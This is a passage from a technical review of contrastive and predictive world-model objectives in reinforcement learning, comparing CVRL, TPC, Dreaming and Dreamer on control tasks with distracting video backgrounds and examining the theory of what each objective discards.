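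The contrastive bound saturates at $\ln K$, which explains why a contrastive state can leave something out, but not why it would leave out the background. If each sequence has a different moving video behind the robot, a state that records which video and frame are showing reaches $\ln K$ without recording the robot. A state that records the robot's pose precisely enough might also reach it. Which one training finds depends on which is easier to learn, not on the bound.

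### Tighter bounds do not give better features

Experiments by Tschannen and colleagues suggest that mutual information is not what makes contrastive features useful. As the previous section described, when the task was to match the two halves of a digit, the bilinear score gave better features for a linear classifier than a small neural network did, even though its bound on mutual information was looser.

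Their cleanest experiment used encoders that are invertible by construction. An invertible encoder loses nothing, so the true mutual information is the same whatever the weights, and already at its maximum before training starts. Training with InfoNCE improved the classifier anyway, to above the 85% or so that it gets from raw pixels. Tschannen and colleagues then took the same architecture and trained it adversarially, to make the linear classifier's job as hard as possible. The result was worse than raw pixels, and it too preserved all the information. (A PNG file makes the same point. It holds everything in the picture, and a linear classifier would get very little out of its bytes.)

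In a further test, a convolutional encoder and a fully connected one were forced to reach the same value of the bound on mutual information. The convolutional features were clearly better, although the two architectures did equally well when trained directly on the labels. The estimated amount of information therefore doesn't explain the difference.

One result from Tschannen and colleagues bears on whether a learned embedding discards irrelevant detail. They added the same random noise pattern to both halves of each digit, so the halves shared the noise and an encoder that maximized mutual information would have kept it. The encoder began as nearly a plain copy of its input and became steadily harder to invert during training, and they conclude that it was heavily attenuating part of the noise. Their measure shows that some directions of the input shrank relative to others, but it doesn't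 identify which ones. The noise was also weak, with a standard deviation of 0.05 against 0.3 for the pixels, so it is a poor stand-in for a street scene.

InfoNCE can be viewed as a form of metric learning, where a model learns a distance that is smaller between matching items than between mismatched ones. On that view, a simple score is just a simple distance, and there is no reason to make it more flexible. The choice of negatives, the mismatched items, becomes central.

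A simple score can also fail. Aitchison and Ganev made a video of three balls bouncing around in a square, each moving by its full diameter between frames, and trained an encoder to match successive frames. With the usual bilinear score, the encoder failed to recover the balls' positions, even with a supervised linear layer on top. It succeeded with a score that falls off with the distance between the two representations. The bilinear score grows without limit as the second representation gets longer in the right direction, so it cannot express the fact that each ball will be near its previous position. In both studies, the improvement came from a score that suited the structure of the data, which mutual information does not measure.

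### When predicting in latent space wins

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, compared two ways of learning features without labels and derived exact solutions for both in the simplified case of linear networks. In reconstruction, a model receives an altered copy of an input and has to restore the original. In joint embedding, it receives two altered copies and has to give them the same representation, while a constraint keeps it from giving every input the same representation. Joint embedding includes contrastive methods and several methods that use no negatives.

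Their data have some relevant components and some irrelevant ones, which contain only noise. The alterations add generic noise, plus extra noise of the same kind that already fills the irrelevant components, scaled by a factor $\alpha$. With unlimited data, each method recovers exactly the relevant components only if $\alpha$ is large enough. Where the generic noise affects only the relevant components, the conditions reduce to

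$$\text{joint embedding: } \alpha^2 > \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}, \qquad \text{reconstruction: } \alpha^2 > \frac{\lambda}{\eta^2} - 1.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the variance of the strongest irrelevant component, while $\delta$ and $\eta$ depend only on the relevant components and the generic noise. The strength of the irrelevant content appears in the reconstruction condition and not in the other. If the relevant components have variance 1 and the generic noise does too, then $\delta = \eta^2 = 0.5$, which gives these thresholds:

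| Variance of the irrelevant content | $\alpha$ must exceed, for reconstruction | $\alpha$ must exceed, for joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1 |

Reconstruction is safer when the irrelevant content is weak, and joint embedding is safer when it is strong. In this example, the safer method changes at the point where the irrelevant content varies as much as the relevant content.

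The joint-embedding condition requires an irrelevant component's correlation between the two altered copies, $1/(1+\alpha^2)$, to be lower than $\delta$, the correlation of the least stable relevant component. So joint embedding keeps the components that agree best between the copies, however faint they are, while reconstruction favors those that vary most. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, describes this as the difference between principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, and canonical correlation analysis, which finds what two sets of measurements have in common. In a small linear simulation with a "noisy TV" as the distractor, Huang's latent-prediction models filtered out high-variance noise that ruined the reconstruction models.

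A world model has no artificially altered views, but successive frames can serve as the two views. A background redrawn at random in every frame has no correlation across frames, so a model that matches frames across time should discard it first. A still background is perfectly correlated across frames, so the model should discard it last. Contrasting a state with its own frame is like comparing a view with itself. In the linear theory, every encoder that meets the constraint then scores perfectly, so the loss is the same whether the encoder keeps the robot or the background. The analogy is loose because the theory does not include actions, rewards or nonlinear networks.

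Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on corrupted photographs. Between the mildest and most severe corruption, a linear classifier on features from MAE, a reconstruction method, lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average over three kinds of corruption. The loss was 10.5% with DINO and 12.4% with BYOL, two joint-embedding methods. Neither DINO nor BYOL uses negatives, so this is evidence for predicting in latent space rather than for contrast.

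Both methods need that minimum $\alpha$ even with infinite data. A supervised model does not, because the same label appears with many different noise patterns in its training data, so it learns to ignore them. In a world model, the closest equivalent to a label is the reward.

### What future-frame contrast can safely discard

All this concerns what an objective drops, and a control agent also needs to know that the loss is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for Temporal Predictive Coding (TPC), which uses future-frame contrast. Their encoder $E$ turns each image into a code, and the contrastive term maximizes a bound on

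$$I\big(E(o_t);\; E(o_{<t}),\, a_{<t}\big),$$

the information that past codes and past actions carry about the present code. The lemma supposes an encoder $E^*$ that truly maximizes this quantity, and a reward predictor that recovers the reward perfectly from the code. It then states that no additional encoder $E'$, whatever it records about the images, could help a policy earn more. The proof runs as follows:

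1. Suppose $E'$ recorded something that helped to link past and present. The two encoders together would then score higher than $E^*$, which contradicts the assumption that $E^*$ is the best. So adding $E'$ adds no information.
2. It follows that past readings of $E'$ do not help to predict the next code from $E^*$, and that the present reading of $E'$ depends on the past only through the present code.
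3. The reward depends only on the code from $E^*$. To a policy, the readings of $E'$ are therefore like dice rolled afresh at each step, with odds that depend only on the current code.
4. A policy that consults dice is a mixture of policies that do not, and the best policy in a mixture does at least as well as the mixture.

An optimal encoder can discard television static behind the robot, the standard example of a distractor, because past frames don't predict the static, it doesn't help predict future frames, and the agent doesn't need to see it. But the encoder keeps the colour of a traffic light that changes at random, because the current colour helps predict the colour in the next frame.

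The lemma requires that the reward be readable from a single observation, but the cheetah task rewards running speed, which a single image does not show. The objective must also be maximized exactly. Step 1 further requires that the combination of $E^*$ and $E'$ be one of the available encoders, which is not guaranteed when the encoder's output is small and fixed in size. The model that Nguyen and colleagues train also includes a current-frame term to prevent collapse, which the lemma does not cover.

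Nguyen and colleagues note that the objective does not actively penalize nuisance information and that predictable content is not necessarily relevant. They expect TPC to leave out unpredictable content only when the code has limited room, because predictable content then takes priority. The lemma's guarantee, however, holds when room is unlimited, and in that case nothing forces the static out of the code. Limited room removes the static but also breaks the guarantee, because a predictable video may take the space needed for the robot's joints. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that natural video is a predictable nuisance, so their theory does not cover it.

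### Which information is enough for control

TPC includes past actions in what it contrasts, and this turns out to matter a great deal. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, studied the simpler setting in which the agent observes the full state $S$ and learns a compressed representation $Z$. They call a representation sufficient if, whenever it merges two states, every action has the same optimal long-run value in both. Merging two such states can do no harm. They assumed that the data cover every state and that training finds the exact maximum, so any failure is the fault of the objective. They examined three:

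- *Forward information*, $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$: how well the present representation and the action predict the next representation.
- *State-only information*, $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$: the same without the action. Contrastive Predictive Coding in its original form, with no actions, is of this type.
- *Inverse information*, $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$: how well two representations reveal the action taken between them.

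Forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. If the representation and action predict the next state as well as the full state and action would, they also predict all later rewards, and therefore the value of each action, equally well.

A world with four states shows why state-only information is not sufficient. From both $s_0$ and $s_3$, one action leads to $s_1$ and the other to $s_2$, but the action that reaches $s_2$ from $s_0$ reaches $s_1$ from $s_3$. From $s_1$ and $s_2$, the actions lead back to $s_0$ or $s_3$. Only $s_2$ gives a reward, and the data-collection policy picks actions at random.

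A representation that keeps all four states has 2 bits of entropy. Once the present state is known, 1 bit of uncertainty remains about the next one, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the representation merges $s_0$ with $s_3$, its entropy falls to 1.5 bits, and the remaining uncertainty falls to 0.5 bits because the step out of $s_1$ or $s_2$ is now certain. The mutual information is still 1 bit, so the objective scores both representations equally. But an agent using the merged one cannot determine which action leads to the reward, and Rakelly and colleagues found that it earns 0.5 where the optimum is 1.0. Forward information, which includes the action, favors the full representation, with 2 bits against 1 bit for the merged one.

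Inverse information fails differently. It needs only what reveals the agent's own actions, so it can omit anything the agent does not control. In the counterexample, one action leads to the reward from $s_0$ and the other from $s_1$. A representation that merges the two states still allows the action to be inferred from what follows, so it maximizes the objective, but the agent again earns half the optimum. Adding a term for the immediate reward does not help if $s_0$ and $s_1$ give the same reward. World models, which rely on reward prediction to keep the state relevant, could fail in the same way because states with equal immediate rewards can require different actions.

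Rakelly and colleagues saw both failures in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 random transitions, froze it, and trained an agent on its output. The inverse objective discarded information about the fruit, which the paddle does not control. In a version where the paddle is a gripper that has to be open, the state-only objective discarded information about whether the gripper was open, because a single action sets this and the previous state does not predict it. Agents trained on these representations did badly, and did worse when ten coloured circles were placed at random behind the game in every frame. Forward information worked in every version, including one where the circles bounced predictably.

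The guarantee for forward information has a gap when the reward depends on the action as well as the state. The objective can then discard information the agent needs. Suppose a lamp shows which of two buttons gives a reward, and the rewarded button is chosen at random at each step. The lamp can't be predicted from the past and doesn't affect the next state, so a representation can maximize forward information without encoding it. The agent then has to guess which button to press. A world model with a reward predictor is still trained to encode the lamp, because the lamp helps predict the reward.

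The larger limitation is that forward information has to keep everything predictable, including predictable parts of the background. Rakelly and colleagues warn that with a more complex background, a small model might represent the moving scenery and miss the fruit. They conjecture that no smaller representation than one that keeps everything predictable would be sufficient for every reward. That seems plausible, since one possible reward depends on how the agent reacts to the video. A model can safely discard a predictable background only if it has information about which rewards matter.

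Knowing what the actions affect is not a full substitute, as the lost fruit shows, but it can help to organize the state. A standard action-conditioned predictor does not separate what the action changes from what would have happened anyway. *Dueling World Models* (2026) addresses this with a predictor that has a pathway for the action's effects, which cannot carry variation common to all actions. The aim is to control where the model represents the distractor, without removing it. A falling fruit moves the same way whatever the paddle does, so it falls outside this pathway, as a background video does, but the representation can still keep it.

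## Control experiments that contrast the current frame

Hafner and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2019, on 20 control tasks with plain backgrounds. They trained three versions of Dreamer, one with reconstruction, one with a current-frame contrastive loss, and one with reward prediction alone. All three learned their policies in the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of the world model's loss.

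Reconstruction did best on most tasks. The contrastive version solved about half of them, and the reward-only version did not learn enough, though Hafner and colleagues thought it might with more experience. They reported the contrastive returns only as learning curves over five seeds, so there is no average to compare with reconstruction's 823. They note that the contrastive bound can extract only a limited amount of information efficiently, but they did not test whether that caused the shortfall. The backgrounds were also still, which suits reconstruction, so the experiment did not test the contrastive objective with distracting backgrounds, where it has the most to offer.

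Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, again used plain backgrounds, and one of their baselines was a DreamerV3 agent with InfoNCE. Their own loss, which needs no negatives, performed about as well as the baselines on 20 standard tasks. They also made five tasks harder by shrinking the important objects, for example by cutting the reacher's target to a third of its size. The new loss beat the baselines by a wide margin on these tasks, where a contrastive loss might be expected to do well. They left moving backgrounds to future work.

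### CVRL with and without video

Ma and colleagues tested CVRL on ten tasks, each in a clean version and a version with ImageNet video behind the robot. They trained for 5 million steps and averaged over three seeds. They used the published figures for Dreamer's clean returns and ran its official code themselves on the video versions. The table lists six of the ten tasks, and its last row averages all ten. In finger-spin, a two-jointed finger has to keep an object spinning.

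| Task | CVRL, clean | Dreamer, clean | CVRL, video | Dreamer, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 980.3 | 961.7 | 941.5 | 206.6 |
| Walker-run | 377.7 | 824.6 | 382.1 | 82.7 |
| Cheetah-run | 528.1 | 894.5 | 248.7 | 100.7 |
| Finger-spin | 717.8 | 498.8 | 850.4 | 13.6 |
| Cartpole-swingup | 863.4 | 833.6 | 413.8 | 117.6 |
| Pendulum-swingup | 912.1 | 833.0 | 842.9 | 12.4 |
| Mean of all ten | 826.0 | 865.5 | 727.3 | 111.5 |

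With video backgrounds, CVRL beat Dreamer on every task. It passed *dm_control*'s threshold of 800 on seven of the ten, while Dreamer never scored above 207. Ma and colleagues also ran soft actor-critic (SAC) as a baseline without a world model. On clean tasks, Dreamer's average was more than three times SAC's. With video, SAC averaged 110, about the same as Dreamer, so Dreamer's world model no longer gave it an advantage.

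CVRL did slightly better than Dreamer on most of the clean tasks, but much worse on the two running tasks. Its cheetah return of 528.1 corresponds to an average speed of about 5.3 metres per second, against 8.9 for Dreamer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a better choice of negatives might help. CVRL was still a strong agent for 2020. On seven of the nine tasks with a published score for D4PG, a model-free agent trained for 100 million steps, CVRL beat that score or came within 16 points of it.

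Adding video lowered CVRL's returns by less than 90 points on most tasks, but halved them on cheetah-run and cartpole-swingup. On finger-spin, the return rose by 133 points. This is probably chance, since a distracting video has no obvious way of helping, and it gives a rough idea of how much a three-seed average can vary. Dreamer's deficit with video is much larger than this variation on nearly every task.

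### Separating the loss from the other additions

Those comparisons don't establish that the contrastive loss was responsible, because CVRL also adds SAC and planning. Ma and colleagues therefore ran four more variants with video backgrounds, changing one thing at a time.

| Variant | Walker-walk | Cheetah-run | Quadruped-walk | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CVRL | 941.5 | 248.7 | 878.7 | 727.3 |
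| Reconstruction instead of contrast | 297.7 | 113.3 | 157.3 | 151.3 |
| Reward prediction only | 197.9 | 284.8 | 188.7 | 202.0 |
| No planning | 904.8 | 430.1 | 595.2 | 694.8 |
| No SAC | 915.2 | 301.0 | 213.5 | 652.9 |

The second row is the fair test of the loss because that variant keeps SAC and planning and differs from CVRL only in how it learns from images. Its return was lower than CVRL's on all ten tasks. SAC and planning helped the reconstruction model only a little, raising its average return from 112 for plain Dreamer to 151. Switching from reconstruction to contrast added another 576 points.

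With a video playing, the reward-only variant, which has no image loss, beat the reconstruction variant on eight of the ten tasks. Learning to reconstruct the image was therefore usually worse than learning nothing from it directly. But CVRL's average was more than three times as high as that of the reward-only variant, which also has no decoder, so the missing decoder can't fully explain CVRL's success. The contrastive loss must also have added useful information about the images to the state that the reward did not.

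Removing planning had a modest effect, lowering the average return by 33 points and making CVRL worse on eight tasks. Removing SAC lowered the average by 74 points, but nearly all of that came from the four-legged robot, whose return fell from 878.7 to 213.5. On the other nine tasks the average fell from 711 to 702, and on four of them the agent did better without SAC. Ma and colleagues added SAC to compensate for an inaccurate model. The model may have been especially inaccurate for the four-legged robot, but they did not measure its accuracy.

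The ablations include no variant without both SAC and planning, which would be Dreamer with only the loss changed. All four variants were also tested only with video backgrounds, so they can't explain why CVRL performed about as well as Dreamer on most clean tasks. SAC and planning may have compensated for a weaker loss on those tasks. That would fit the 2019 result, in which a contrastive Dreamer without either addition did worse than the original, though that agent also scored image–state pairs differently from CVRL.

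#### Numbers that do not match

Some of these results differ between the text and the table of the CVRL paper. To show that SAC helps, Ma and colleagues write that the return on cheetah-run falls from 497.3 to 301.0 without it. In their table the full agent gets 248.7, so removing SAC improves the return. On finger-spin, the full agent's return is 987.1 in the text and 850.4 in the table. They also write that the reward-only variant does worse in all cases, but in the table it beats the full agent on cheetah-run, 284.8 to 248.7.

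The claim about reward-only would be true if the full agent had scored 497.3, so the text probably describes different runs from the table, though this is a guess. Either way, cheetah-run is poor evidence, because one version of the full agent's score is twice the other, and in the table every variant except reconstruction beats the full agent. The overall conclusion still holds, because the reward-only variant got less than half of CVRL's return on the other nine tasks.

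### Box pushing with moving shadows

Ma and colleagues also built a task in the PyBullet simulator that uses no video. A robot arm has to push a red box to a goal marked by a green ball, and each action sets how far the arm moves in two directions. The box, the goal and the lamp start in new positions every episode. The reward is minus the distance from the box to the goal, with a bonus of 1 when the box arrives. The arm casts a moving shadow and can hide part of the scene.

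Unlike a video of a street scene, which has nothing to do with the robot, the shadow moves because the arm moves, so a state that records the shadow also records something about the arm.

CVRL earned the highest reward, finished the task in the fewest steps and learned faster than either baseline. Ma and colleagues say Dreamer struggled because the shadow and the moving arm are hard to reconstruct. But SAC also beat Dreamer here, though it had failed on most of the control tasks. Since CVRL contains SAC and there is no ablation for this task, it isn't clear how much of CVRL's lead came from the contrastive loss.

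### The re-run by the TPC team

In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues ran CVRL as a baseline for their model, TPC, on six tasks with three seeds each, using the settings the CVRL paper recommends. Five of the tasks were among CVRL's original ten. The sixth was hopper-hop, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward.

On the clean versions, CVRL did worse than Dreamer on four of the six tasks. In the original results, Dreamer led on only two of the five shared tasks, so the result must have changed on at least one shared task. Shorter training may explain the difference. The main comparison in the re-run covered 1 million steps, a fifth of what CVRL had originally, and CVRL might learn more slowly than Dreamer. An appendix extends the runs to 2 million steps but compares CVRL only with TPC.

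With video backgrounds, CVRL's returns were lower than the published ones. Nguyen and colleagues attributed this to their use of Kinetics clips instead of ImageNet ones. Each episode had its own video, and they tested the agents on clips held out from training, a precaution that the CVRL paper does not mention. Training time probably mattered too. CVRL's published return on cup-catch with video was 894.2, but in these experiments it made no progress on the task in the first million steps and had learned it by 2 million. No agent learned hopper-hop with a video background.

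The re-run also treated the agents unevenly. For the video tests, Nguyen and colleagues raised the weight on the reward loss for TPC and Dreamer to focus the state on the robot, but kept CVRL's original settings. The raised weight was 1,000 on cartpole-swingup and cup-catch and 100 on the other tasks.

The reward weight changes the loss a lot. With a reward model of variance 1, a reward prediction that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.005 nats. At a weight of 100 the same error adds 0.5 nats, and at 1,000 it adds 5, which is comparable to the ceiling of about 7.8 nats on CVRL's contrastive term. Nguyen and colleagues say that learning the reward jointly with the rest of the model is crucial for every model when the background is natural video, so CVRL might well have done better with the same reward weight. TPC also trained on batches of 250 sequences, compared with 50 for CVRL, which may be another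 advantage for a contrastive model.

The re-run is therefore weak evidence about how CVRL ranks against TPC. It is stronger evidence against reconstruction, because Dreamer failed on all six video tasks even with the heavier reward weights. CVRL was competitive with TPC on walker-run and cheetah-run, so its lead over Dreamer with video held on at least two tasks when another group tested it on different footage.

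Nguyen and colleagues think the weakness is contrasting the current frame, and they point out that TPC, which predicts future frames, did about as well as Dreamer on five of the six clean tasks. They also trained TPC with only its current-frame term, and it failed on all three tasks they tried. But that term had a fixed variance and served only to keep the codes spread out. The failure is therefore weak evidence about CVRL, which scores pairs differently and trains its predictions with a KL term.

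### A larger test in 2023

*Combining Reconstruction and Contrastive Methods for Multimodal Representations in RL* reports a bigger experiment, with seven control tasks, five seeds and colour driving clips from Kinetics. Each episode used a randomly chosen clip, and the test clips were new to the agent. The current-frame loss was close to CVRL's, with a learned temperature in the score and random cropping. The agents trained for 1 million steps.

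The researchers trained two kinds of agent on the same sort of state, one learning its policy from real transitions with SAC and the other learning in imagination, as Dreamer does. The two did about equally well when the state came from reconstructing images, but the agent that learned in imagination did worse when the state came from a contrastive loss on images. The researchers conclude that contrastive models have trouble learning accurate long-term dynamics. This agrees with the concern that led Ma and colleagues to add SAC, and it may explain why their four-legged robot relied so heavily on SAC.

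The gap nearly closed when the model also reconstructed the robot's own sensor readings, such as joint positions, while still using a contrastive objective for the images. With video backgrounds, the imagination-trained version of this agent almost matched DreamerV3's returns on clean images. Like rewards, sensor readings contain no background, and they give the model an exact target for part of the robot's motion, but an agent with only a camera doesn't have them.

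Returns alone can't show whether a contrastive state excludes the background video, since an agent can succeed with the background in its state, as DreamerV3 did at cube-lifting. The 2023 experiments include some direct evidence, a map of the pixels that most influence the representation in one cheetah scene. The video influenced the representation more in the model that learned only from images, by current-frame contrast, than in the model that also used sensor readings. This single example suggests that removing the decoder did not stop the state from responding to the background.

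The same experiments only partly support the argument against contrasting the current frame. Current-frame contrast tended to give higher returns than future-frame contrast when video played behind the robot. The order reversed when slowly moving disks passed in front of the robot, a setting in which the agent has to remember what it can no longer see.

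## Control experiments that contrast predicted future frames

In future-frame contrast, the model predicts forward from an earlier state using the agent's actions, then has to identify a frame that was not used in the prediction. A moving background helps it identify the frame only to the extent that the model can predict that background, which makes the approach attractive when video plays behind the robot. However, the first Dreamer variant of this kind was developed to address a problem with small objects on plain backgrounds.

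### Small objects that reconstruction loses

In cup-catch, the ball covers very few pixels. If it were 4 pixels across, it would take up about 0.4% of a 64 × 64 image, so leaving it out would barely increase the decoder's reconstruction loss. In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) called this failure *object vanishing* and showed Dreamer reconstructions in which small or thin objects were missing or in the wrong place.

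Their agent, also called Dreaming, drops the decoder and trains as follows:

1. The RSSM encodes the images up to time $t$ into a state.
2. A separate linear model predicts the states for the next three steps. Each predicted state is a matrix times the previous state plus another matrix times the action.
3. A bilinear score compares each predicted state with the images in the batch, and the loss rewards picking the frame that really followed. The sum also includes the current frame, zero steps ahead.

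The agent first takes random 64 × 64 crops from 72 × 72 images, cropping the frames it encodes separately from the frames it has to match, so the model can't match frames by exact pixel position.

The linear model is used only in the contrastive loss. The policy still trains on rollouts from the RSSM, which predicts better over long horizons. Okada and Taniguchi worried that a powerful predictor could link consecutive states however far apart the encoder placed them. A linear predictor is too limited to do this, so the encoder has to keep successive states close together.

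They also tried to derive the objective from the ELBO, which CVRL's derivation does not do for later frames. They replaced the posterior state with the predicted one, which introduces a correction weight, and then treated that weight as a constant. But their linear prediction is a single point with no probability density to put in the weight, so this step motivates the loss without really deriving it. The loss is still a valid lower bound on the information between an earlier state and a later image, and that information can't exceed what the later state holds about its own image.

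Okada and Taniguchi tested 15 tasks with plain backgrounds, using four seeds and about 500,000 steps (100,000 for cup-catch). In UR5-reach a robot arm moves to a goal, and in connector-insert it pushes a millimetre-sized plug into a socket.

| Task | Dreaming | Dreamer | Dreamer with current-frame contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup-catch | 925 | 698 | 609 |
| Reacher-hard | 868 | 8 | 115 |
| Finger-turn-hard | 752 | 264 | 222 |
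| UR5-reach | 845 | 652 | 592 |
| Connector-insert | 629 | 169 | 304 |
| Walker-walk | 469 | 955 | 483 |
| Cheetah-run | 566 | 781 | 303 |
| Hopper-hop | 78 | 172 | 25 |

The first five rows are the tasks where small objects matter most. On these, Dreaming averaged 804 and Dreamer 358. Okada and Taniguchi attribute the gain to removing the decoder, but the current-frame variant also has no decoder and averaged only 368. RAD, a model-free agent that relies on augmentations such as random crops, averaged 577. Most of Dreaming's advantage must therefore come from something other than removing the decoder.

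Their ablations on three of these tasks show what it was:

| Variant | Cup-catch | Reacher-hard | Finger-turn-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dreaming, 3 steps ahead | 925 | 868 | 752 |
| RSSM as the predictor instead of the linear model | 575 | 232 | 263 |
| No random crops | 866 | 11 | 114 |
| 1 step ahead | 280 | 234 | 354 |
| 5 steps ahead | 734 | 561 | 468 |
| 7 steps ahead | 736 | 471 | 715 |

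Without the crops, Dreaming scored 11 on reacher-hard, about the same as Dreamer's 8, so predicting three steps ahead was not enough to make the model track a tiny target. Every variant that changed one ingredient did worse, usually by a lot. The ranking of the longer horizons is uncertain because there were only four seeds and many entries had standard deviations of 300 or more.

The ablation also helps explain why the InfoNCE baseline of Morihira and colleagues, which used no image augmentation, did badly on their tasks with shrunken objects. They avoided augmentation because the right kind depends on the task. Random shifts can push a small object out of the frame, and changing the colours is harmful when colour matters. Similarly, Okada and Taniguchi found that adding colour changes to the crops lowered the return on finger-turn-hard from 752 to 399.

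### The floor that contrast loses

Dreaming did much worse than Dreamer on walker-walk, cheetah-run and hopper-hop. In these tasks the camera follows the robot, so the clearest sign of forward motion is the checkered floor sliding past. When Okada and Taniguchi trained a separate decoder on Dreaming's frozen cheetah-run states, the decoded images lacked the floor pattern. They think the robot's pose is enough to tell frames apart, so the loss doesn't push the state to encode the floor.

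Ignoring the background is a mistake here, and it probably was when Kim and colleagues left the ground out of their mask for the running cheetah.

Okada and Taniguchi (2022), in *Dreaming V2*, reran the comparison on a newer code base, and the gap remained. Dreaming scored 542 on cheetah-run against 776 for Dreamer, and 518 on walker-walk against 906. DreamingV2 replaces the continuous random state with 32 categorical variables and uses the RSSM itself instead of the linear predictor. It scored 768 on cheetah-run and 857 on walker-walk, still behind the 811 and 951 of DreamerV2, which reconstructs images from the same kind of state. The contrastive objective therefore doesn't fix the size of the floor problem, but DreamingV2 made both changes at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which one helped.

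When Okada and Taniguchi trained DreamingV2 with Dreaming's objective alone, the contrastive loss did not improve at all. It began to improve after they added a contrastive term for the current frame, which compares two augmented copies of the same image.

### TPC's four terms and the collapse they prevent

Temporal Predictive Coding also needs a current-frame term. Its encoder turns each image into a code of 30 numbers, with no randomness, and the RSSM forecasts the next code. Nguyen and colleagues train the model by maximizing a weighted sum of four terms:

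- *Future-frame contrast* (weight 1). The RSSM reads the past codes and actions and outputs a Gaussian forecast of the next code. The score is the probability density that this forecast gives to the code the encoder actually produced. The negatives are forecasts made from the pasts of unrelated trajectories, so the model has to match each code with its own history.
- *Consistency* (weight 0.1). This is the logarithm of the same density, without any comparison. Contrast alone only requires the right forecast to beat its rivals, and the policy needs forecasts that are accurate in themselves.
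- *Current-frame contrast* (weight 1). The model has to tell each image's code from the codes of other images, using a Gaussian score of fixed width.
- *Reward prediction* (weight 1 on clean tasks).

The consistency term causes collapse. Suppose the encoder shrinks all its codes to a tenth of their size and the Gaussian forecasts shrink with them. Each Gaussian becomes ten times narrower, and so ten times taller, in each dimension, which raises the log-density of a 30-number code by 30 × ln 10, or about 69 nats. The future-frame contrast stays the same because it compares densities with one another, so the common factor cancels. The encoder can therefore keep shrinking its codes until every image has practically the same one.

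An earlier method tried to keep the codes from shrinking by adding noise of a fixed size to the future code. Codes that lie closer together than the noise become hard to tell apart, so shrinking worsens the contrastive term. Nguyen and colleagues found that this was not enough and added the current-frame term, whose fixed width keeps the codes of different images apart. Without that term, training was unstable and performance was poor on the three tasks they tried. Even with it, raising the weight of the consistency term still led to collapse.

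During training, the RSSM receives exact codes, but in imagined rollouts it receives its own random samples, and errors build up. TPC therefore also adds noise to the RSSM's inputs during training, in the same amount as the model's own forecasts contain. Returns on the clean tasks fell considerably without this noise.

### TPC with video backgrounds

In the Kinetics tests by Nguyen and colleagues, TPC clearly outperformed Dreamer, CVRL and DBC on cartpole-swingup and pendulum-swingup after 1 million steps, but it only matched CVRL on the two running tasks. No method worked on hopper-hop or cup-catch at that point. Nguyen and colleagues note that the robot is tiny relative to the background in both tasks, and that hopper-hop is very hard even with a plain background. By 2 million steps, TPC had learned cup-catch but not hopper-hop.

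CURL, a further baseline, is a model-free agent that trains its encoder to match two random crops of the same image. Although it has no memory and makes no predictions, it beat TPC on walker-run. TPC was clearly better on three other tasks.

The TPC results are learning curves, so the best numbers come from another group. In *DreamerPro*, Deng, Jang and Ahn (2021) rebuilt TPC on a newer version of Dreamer's code and gave every model the same heavy reward weight of 1,000 in the video tests, which removed one uneven condition from the original comparison. They ran three seeds for 1 million steps, with separate videos for training and testing.

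| Task | Dreamer, clean | TPC, clean | Dreamer, video | TPC, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 820 (sparse reward) | 770 (sparse reward) | 126 | 521 |
| Cheetah-run | 840 | 782 | 30 | 444 |
| Cup-catch | 967 | 948 | 88 | 477 |
| Finger-spin | 559 | 524 | 10 | 655 |
| Reacher-easy | 721 | 503 | 82 | 462 |
| Walker-run | 737 | 222 | 35 | 161 |

With video backgrounds, TPC outperforms Dreamer by a wide margin on every task, with an average return of 453 against 62. On clean backgrounds, TPC's returns are lower than Dreamer's on all six tasks, slightly on most but by a lot on reacher-easy and walker-run. Nguyen and colleagues found little such gap on most of their clean tasks, so its size depends on the implementation and the choice of tasks.

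The cup-catch score of 477 is also much higher than the original result at the same number of steps. The original had already used a reward weight of 1,000 on that task, so the newer code base probably explains the improvement.

The floor problem might explain part of the walker-run result, since that task rewards speed. But the cheetah task also rewards speed, and TPC lost only 58 points there. On walker-run, adding video lowered TPC's return by only 61 points, so most of the problem was already present without distractors.

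TPC did not transfer well to more complicated scenes. DreamingV2 used TPC as a baseline on five simulated robot-arm tasks with a 3D view and no added distractors, running eight seeds. On the cube-lifting task, TPC scored 24, against 134 for Dreamer and 327 for DreamingV2. TPC did no better than Dreamer on three of the other four tasks and beat it by only 15 points on the fourth.

### What TPC's state contains

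There is more direct evidence about what TPC's state encodes than about what CVRL's does. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the background with a randomly chosen one at every time step, so that only the robot was predictable. They trained separate decoders on the frozen representations of TPC, Dreamer, and a model trained with only the current-frame term. TPC's decoder reconstructed the robot accurately but not the background, while Dreamer's reconstructed most of the image but not the robot. Reconstructions from the third model were mostly unrecognizable, and only TPC learned the task.

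The TPC lemma permits a model to discard such a background but does not guarantee that it will. In this setting, unlike with natural video, TPC could learn the task even with a reward model trained separately from the encoder.

Real video is harder to explain, because much of it is predictable and the lemma does not cover it. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues ran the decoder test with Kinetics backgrounds, TPC's codes favoured the robot, while Dreamer's included both robot and background. They offer two guesses:

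- Natural video may contain a lot of truly unpredictable content, such as camera shake or things that enter the frame, and TPC discards that part. (The examples are illustrations; they give none.)
- Much of the rest may be predictable in principle but too hard for their recurrent network, so that for this model it is as good as noise. They connect this to *usable information*, the information that a predictor with limited computing power can actually extract.

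If the second guess is right, TPC's robustness depends on the model being too weak to predict traffic. A larger network trained on more data might learn to predict the cars' motion, and the objective would reward it for doing so. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the size of the network, so their experiments don't test this.

### CoRe and the prior state

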